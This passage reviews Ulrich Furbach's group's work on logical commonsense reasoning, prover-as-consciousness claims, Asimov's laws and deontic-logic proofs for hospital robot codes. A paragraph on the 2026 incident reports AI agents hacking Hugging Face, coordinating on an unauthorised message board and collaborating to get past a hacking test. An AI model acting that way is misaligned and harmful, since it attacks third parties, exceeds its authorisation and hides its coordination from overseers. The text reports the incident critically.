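The figures for the later systems come from *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024), which counts human performance as 100 per cent. COPA thus went from being a hard test when CoRg began to an easy one soon after it ended. Some early successes were less impressive than they looked. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) found that clues in the wording of the answers let a model choose without understanding the causal link. The questions have also been online for years, so newer models may have seen them in training. Still, language models now handle this sort of everyday judgement well without a prover or a hand-built store of axioms.

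The Koblenz group's main argument for logic was that a statistical system cannot explain its answers. A language model can now give a reason for any answer, but that reason may not be the one that produced it. Every step in Hyper's tree can be inspected, but in CoRg the neural network chose the answer, so Hyper's steps did not explain the choice. One question was about a frozen pond, and the right answer was that people skated on it. The best explanation Siebert and colleagues could extract was that freezing involves cooling, which they acknowledged did not explain the skating.

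### Letting the prover's mind wander

Schon, Furbach and the cognitive scientist Marco Ragni later made use of the loose connection between question and inference by treating the system as a model of associative thinking, in which one idea leads to another without strict rules. Hyper runs for 30 seconds on a sentence and some selected knowledge. A second program sorts the words in the result into groups of similar meaning and picks one group as the new focus. The system then selects knowledge about those words, and the cycle repeats.

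One run that started from the dog and its bone went through animals, gardening and lawns to the weather, and another ended with robes and suits. One chain that started from the injured paw led through stitches and gauze to infection, which points to the vet. Another went from injury to battle and ended at "military". Schon and colleagues suggested generating several chains for each answer and comparing the averages. They call the experiments a first feasibility study and chose the examples by inspecting the output of many settings. The chains' resemblance to daydreams is weak evidence that people's thoughts move in the same way.

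They had better results with a creativity test in which the task is to find a word that connects three others, such as "flower" for tulip, daisy and vase. The right word was among the first ten suggestions for 28 of 48 problems. But this experiment used only word embeddings, so it did not test what logic contributes.

### Is the prover a theatre of consciousness?

The mind-wandering program first appeared in the 2020 paper by Barthelmeß and colleagues, as part of their argument that Hyper, together with a large knowledge base, can be interpreted as a conscious system. They rely mainly on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars developed from the 1980s on. The theory starts from the observation that the brain stores an enormous amount and does many things at once without our noticing, yet we can keep only about seven items in mind and follow one conversation at a time.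 Baars compares the mind to a theatre where many processes work in the dark, and what enters the spotlight becomes conscious and available to all of them.

The three researchers match the parts of the theatre with parts of their system:

| Theatre | In the mind | In the Koblenz system |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Working memory | The branch that Hyper is extending |
| Spotlight | Attention | The choice of facts and clauses for the next step |
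| Actors | Contents competing for attention | Applications of inference rules |
| Backstage | Context that shapes the scene | Hyper's control strategy |
| Audience | Long-term memory and unconscious skills | The knowledge base and the methods of selecting from it |

They stress that Hyper came to resemble the theatre because it had to find a few relevant facts among millions, not because anyone designed it as a model of the mind. This suggests only that a brain and a prover with a large knowledge base face a similar problem of selection, and that a small workspace is one way to deal with it.

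The comparison does not show that Hyper is conscious, because it is loose enough to fit many programs. In a chess computer, for example, the stage could be the line of play under examination, the spotlight the choice of the next move, and the audience the library of openings. The roles have also changed. The actors were originally inference steps, but in Furbach (2024), *On Reasoning, Commonsense Knowledge, and Consciousness*, they are pieces of formulas. An important part of Baars's theory also has no clear counterpart. His audience consists of many active processes that receive whatever is in the spotlight, whereas ConceptNet is a passive store of statements that another program has to search.

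Even a perfect match would help only if the theory were a sufficient account of consciousness. Albrecht Kiel, who replied to Furbach in the same journal issue, cites J. W. Dalton's objection that the theory leaves out conscious experience. On this view, the theory explains at most what consciousness does for thinking, which a program could do without feeling anything. Kiel (2024) adds in *Artificial Intelligence Against the Backdrop of an Adequately Differentiated Anthropology* that the theory is only one of several.

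Barthelmeß and colleagues have a partial answer, since they also draw on two theories that treat consciousness as a matter of degree. One is Patrick Spät's gradual panpsychism, which holds that even electrons have rudimentary mental properties. If that is right, both Hyper and a light switch have some too, and the comparison with the theatre is unnecessary. The other is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which assigns a system a number, Φ, for how far its parts work together as a whole. The three suggest that one could in principle calculate Φ for their system, but they did not do so, and the calculation is not feasible for networks of realistic size. The theory also concerns causal interactions between the parts of a system, and a link between two words in a database is not obviously a causal interaction.

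They quote Baars's warning that metaphors are always partly wrong. Furbach is more cautious in his 2024 essay, where he writes only of "remarkable parallels" with the theory and adds that one cannot separate the brain from a body situated in the world. Hyper has no body, so this point counts against the earlier interpretation.

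## Robots, fear and machine ethics

Furbach came to the ethics of robots through cultural history and logic. He and Barthelmeß first wrote about artificial beings in myth, literature and art in a German book, *IRobot – uMan*. They later dated it to 2011, but a press release from Universität Koblenz-Landau, *Künstliche Intelligenz aus ungewohnten Perspektiven* (2019), gives 2012. The press release announced their next book, which explains AI methods with the philosopher Henri Bergson and the novelists Marcel Proust and Vladimir Nabokov as guides. One of the book's themes is that people project feelings onto others, which leads them to treat a robot as if it had the emotions it displays.

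Furbach's work on logic led to machine ethics by way of psychology. In the Wason selection task, people decide which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Fewer than 25 per cent succeed when the rule links vowels to even numbers, but 75 per cent succeed when it forbids people under 21 to drink beer. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, Furbach and Schon (2014) treated such rules as statements about what ought to be so and used Hyper to work out when a card needs checking. They ended by noting that researchers had begun to write codes of conduct for robots in the same kind of logic.

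### Do robots need Asimov's laws?

Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws in a 1942 short story, "Runaround". The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Asimov disliked the usual plot in which a robot turns on its creator, who then has to destroy it, and the laws let him avoid it.

Barthelmess and Furbach (2013), in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?*, object that this remedy takes the danger for granted. If creators have to build in laws to protect themselves, robots must be dangerous in general. The two set out to explain where that assumption comes from, and their argument has six steps:

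1. Early makers of artificial beings showed no fear of them.
2. Western fear of robots comes from religious bans on playing God, from the Industrial Revolution and from the unease that almost-human machines cause.
3. Japan lacks that history and also lacks the fear.
4. The fear is therefore cultural, and robots are no real menace.
5. Engineers already design machines such as cars to protect people, so nobody needs to teach robots the laws.
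6. Some people do build robots in order to harm others, and the law should forbid this.

The evidence that people once did not fear robots starts with the *Iliad*, in which golden handmaids with sense, voice and strength work for the lame smith-god Hephaestus. In another Greek myth, the sculptor Pygmalion falls in love with his ivory statue, and the goddess Aphrodite brings her to life. Leonardo da Vinci designed a programmable vehicle and a roaring lion. Later craftsmen built figures that wrote letters, drew pictures or played music. From 1770, Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing "Turk" fooled audiences for decades, and Barthelmess and Furbach suspect that people in the age of reason wanted to believe in it.

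Hardly any of these machines could have hurt anyone. A doll that writes letters gives its maker nothing to fear, so the maker's calm is weak evidence about machines that drive or shoot. The Greek stories don't show how human inventors felt either, because gods do the crucial work in both. The literary record is also too dark to support the argument well. The two list E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*, about a student in love with an automaton, among the descendants of Pygmalion, but the student goes mad and jumps to his death from a tower.

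They first explain the later fear through religion. In the Bible, God punishes people who try to become like him, as at the Tower of Babel. In the similar legend of the Golem, Rabbi Löw of Prague makes a man of clay to protect the Jewish community, forgets to deactivate him on the Sabbath, and has to destroy him. The gods of Greek tragedy also punish arrogance, which is hard to reconcile with the use of Greek myth as evidence of a fearless age. They point out that *Frankenstein* fits the pattern less well than its reputation suggests, because Mary Shelley's creature turns violent only after people reject him.

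The Industrial Revolution is a stranger example to choose. Working conditions became much worse, the Luddites in England smashed weaving machines, and Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime. If the machines made workers' lives worse, as Barthelmess and Furbach describe, then this part of the fear is based on experience and is more than a cultural habit. They could answer that the factory owners did the harm, but people who fear robots may well be thinking of the owners too.

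Their third explanation is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori described in 1970. People feel more at ease with a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human and suddenly repels them. They feel at ease again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Movement makes the effect stronger. One possible reason is that an almost-human robot reminds people of death, and in experiments such reminders make people favour those who share their beliefs. Another is that such a robot, like a zombie, seems to fall between the living and the lifeless. Both ideas could explain unease at a lifelike face, but not fear of a drone, which looks nothing like a person. It is also odd to explain a Western fear by an effect that a Japanese engineer described.

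The two argue that people in Japan see robots differently. The comic-book robot Astro Boy is a hero, and in 2007 the foreign ministry made him its envoy for safe travel abroad. In traditional Shinto everything has a spirit, robots included, and no rule forbids people to create life. Industrial growth after the Second World War improved living conditions, so Japanese workers had no reason to fight machines. The two also borrow the historian Bruce Mazlish's idea that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud each destroyed a Western belief about humanity's special place, and that robots now threaten a fourth, the separation of body and mind. On this view, Japan does not dread the fourth shock because it did not go through the first three.

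The economic history is shaky, because Japan had been industrialising since the late nineteenth century and its early textile mills were notorious. More importantly, the difference itself may not exist. Barthelmess and Furbach report that the android researcher Karl MacDorman compared staff at Japanese and American universities and could not show a difference. They suggest that highly educated people may be untypical. That is possible, but then their only evidence is examples, and Western films also have lovable robots, such as R2-D2.

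Even if all the history were right, it would not show that there is "no real menace by robots", because a fear can be justified wherever it comes from. A child may learn to fear wolves from a fairy tale, but wolves can still be dangerous. The history could support the weaker claim that people would fear robots whether or not robots were dangerous. In that case the fear is not evidence of danger, and one has to examine the machines to find out whether there is any.

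The two do this briefly, and it is the best part of the essay. Modern cars brake for obstacles and park themselves, and computers do much of the flying on an airliner. Engineers design these systems to prevent accidents, and nobody has demanded that they contain Asimov's laws. In effect, the first law is already in the engineers' specification. This argument is convincing for a machine with a narrow task whose behaviour its engineers have specified and tested.

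This argument is much less convincing for systems that acquire their behaviour in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to find a way past a common hacking test, according to figures from the investigation published in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had not designed its agents to attack another company, but its good intentions did not prevent the attack.

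The best reply is that Asimov's laws would not have helped either. Breaking into a company's computers arguably injures no human being. Developers also cannot install a law in a trained system, as Asimov's fictional engineers do. They can only train the system to follow it and test the result, with the same uncertainty as for any other goal. Asimov based many of his plots on the laws' failures. In "Runaround", a robot circles a dangerous pool because its orders send it there and the third law drives it back. The conclusion that nobody needs to teach robots these particular laws therefore still holds, although the claim that robots are no menace does not.

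### A ban on harmful robots

Barthelmess and Furbach make an exception for machines built to hurt people. Their example is the use of drones against suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. They believe the public would be slower to accept the same strikes from manned aircraft, so robots make covert or illegal warfare easier. They therefore propose a rule for people instead of machines, which would forbid anyone to build or use robots that violate Asimov's first law. Their model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and use of chemical weapons and requires states to destroy their stocks.

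Read literally, this would ban far too much. The first law also covers harm through inaction, so a robot vacuum cleaner that rolls past someone having a heart attack would break it. The two clearly mean machines designed to do harm, but that category is still broad. It includes remote-controlled drones as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

They admit that a ban would be hard to police, since anyone can arm a harmless drone. Ordinary industrial chemicals can also be used as weapons, so the chemical weapons treaty defines a weapon partly by its intended purpose, and inspectors visit chemical plants. Inspectors can measure stocks of a chemical, but the software that turns a camera drone into a weapon is easy to copy and hide.

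Governments have been discussing a narrower rule for weapons that can kill without human control, but have made little progress. A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

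A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published in the newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 on the last morning the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" had also disappeared from the text. Countries now have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said this was the 14th year of talks, so they began at about the time of the essay.

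### Proving that a code of conduct works

In 2014, a year after arguing that robots need no laws, Furbach was proving theorems about ethical codes for robots as part of the RatioLog project. The two positions are compatible if the codes are meant for the people who design and approve a robot. Those people need to know what a set of rules implies before they rely on it.

*Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) uses standard deontic logic, which adds two operators to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". □P means "it is obligatory that P", and ◇P means "it is permitted that P". Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, so ◇P is short for ¬□¬P.

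Logicians explain the operators with possible worlds. From a world w one can reach certain other worlds, in which everything that ought to be the case in w is the case. Write R(w, v) for "v is reachable from w". Then:

□P is true in w if and only if P is true in every v for which R(w, v) holds.

◇P is true in w if P is true in at least one reachable world. The logic also has an axiom, □P → ◇P, which means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. This axiom guarantees that at least one ideal world exists, so two obligations cannot contradict each other. People break rules, so the actual world need not be ideal, and □P does not imply P.

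The example comes from Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello, who published it in 2006. Two robots work in a hospital. One can end a patient's life support, and the other can delay the delivery of pain medication. The worst outcome is that both do so. If only the life support ends, the outcome is very bad, and if only the medication is late, it is bad. The best outcome is that neither happens. Hospital managers can choose among four codes:

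| Code | What the code requires | Outcomes possible if the robots obey |
|---|---|---|
| J | The first robot ends life support | Worst or very bad |
| J* | The same as J, and the second robot delays the medication | Worst |
| O | The second robot does not delay the medication | Very bad or best |
| O* | The same as O, and the first robot does not end life support | Best |

To show that O* guarantees the best outcome, Furbach and colleagues assume that O* is in force and that some permitted world lacks the best outcome. O* requires the first robot not to end life support and the second not to delay the medication, so neither happens in that world. This is the best outcome in the ranking, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument fails for O, which has no rule about life support and so permits a world in which the medication arrives on time but the first robot ends life support. J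 and J* require the first robot to end life support.

The researchers translated the problem into description logic, which Hyper can process. Hyper took 2.596 seconds, and Pellet, a reasoner built for description logic, took 2.548. Furbach and colleagues report in the longer version that the proof took Hyper only 0.048 seconds; the translation took the rest. With two possible actions there are only four cases, so these times don't show how either program would handle a realistic ethical code.

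The result also depends entirely on the ranking, which people wrote by hand. If a dying patient has refused further treatment and the managers rank ending life support with timely medication as best, O* forbids the best outcome. None of the four codes alone guarantees that outcome, although J and O together do. Hyper cannot determine which ranking is right, because it processes "best" only as a label.

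Furbach and colleagues ask whether the best outcome "will come to pass" under O*, but they prove only that it does if both robots meet their obligations. A robot with a faulty sensor could still end life support.

It is also hard to express what should happen after a breach. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four statements. A man ought not to steal. He steals. If he steals, he ought to receive a punishment. If he does not steal, he ought not to receive one. Nothing seems wrong with them. Let s stand for "he steals" and p for "he receives a punishment". One translation is:

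- □¬s
- s
- s → □p
- □(¬s → ¬p)

Since he steals, his punishment is obligatory (□p). But in every ideal world he does not steal, so by the last formula he is not punished there, which gives □¬p. Hyper finds the contradiction between these two obligations.

Furbach and colleagues prefer to write the last statement as ¬s → □¬p. This removes the contradiction, but the formula now has no effect, because the man does steal. The first three formulas also imply both □¬s and □p, so in every ideal world he is punished for a theft he did not commit. A hospital rule such as "if a robot has ended life support, it must call a doctor at once" would have the same problem, and a machine that can fail needs such rules.

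Furbach and colleagues acknowledged that deontic logic has several limitations and planned to combine it with logics that allow exceptions. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre also argue, in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), that the paradoxes of deontic logic call for more sophisticated versions of it. Their framework, LogiKEy, lets users try different logics on the same rules. One of their case studies concerns duties that arise after a breach of European data protection law.

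They also want a separate ethical reasoner to check an AI system's proposed critical actions before the system carries them out. This could work even if the system is a neural network whose behaviour nobody can write down as formulas. But the checker would need an accurate description of the situation, and someone would have to write its rules.

### Later views

In *Künstliche Intelligenz, quo vadis?*, Barthelmeß and Furbach (2021) return to these questions, focusing on machine learning, and no longer write that there is no real menace. They warn that a car that keeps learning might come to behave in ways nobody can explain, because a trained network's answers come without reasons. In 2013 they had used the car as their example of safety by design. They now cite the German transport ministry's ethics commission, which in 2017 considered self-learning systems acceptable only for functions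 that do not directly affect safety.

They also doubt that anyone can yet formulate ethical norms so that an AI system can apply them in complex and varied situations. Their example is the trolley problem, in which a train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about the right choice, so an engineer has no agreed answer to program. This doubt fits the earlier argument that engineers should simply build cars to avoid accidents. The hospital proof doesn't remove the doubt, because it was possible only after someone had reduced a hospital to two actions and four outcomes.

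Bias is a new subject in the 2021 essay. If the texts used to train a language model such as GPT-3 contain prejudices against women or Islam, the model will reproduce them. The essay describes research on test data that reveals such bias so that developers can try to counteract it.

They are more relaxed about superintelligence. They compare Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a turning point by 2045, after which AI improves itself beyond human control, with the theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's belief that humanity, the universe and God will become one. They reply that most AI researchers want to support people. This answer is weak because a system may turn out differently from what researchers want, as in the pair's own example of the self-learning car.

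Barthelmeß and Furbach repeat that drones make armed conflict easier to accept, and they call targeted killings a clear breach of international law. They add that AI-based decision systems can react too fast for people to correct them. They mention the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons but don't repeat their proposal for a treaty. They conclude that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and recommend a continuing public debate about its limits and dangers. A brief search found no statement by Furbach from 2022 to 2026 on AI risk, bias or regulation.
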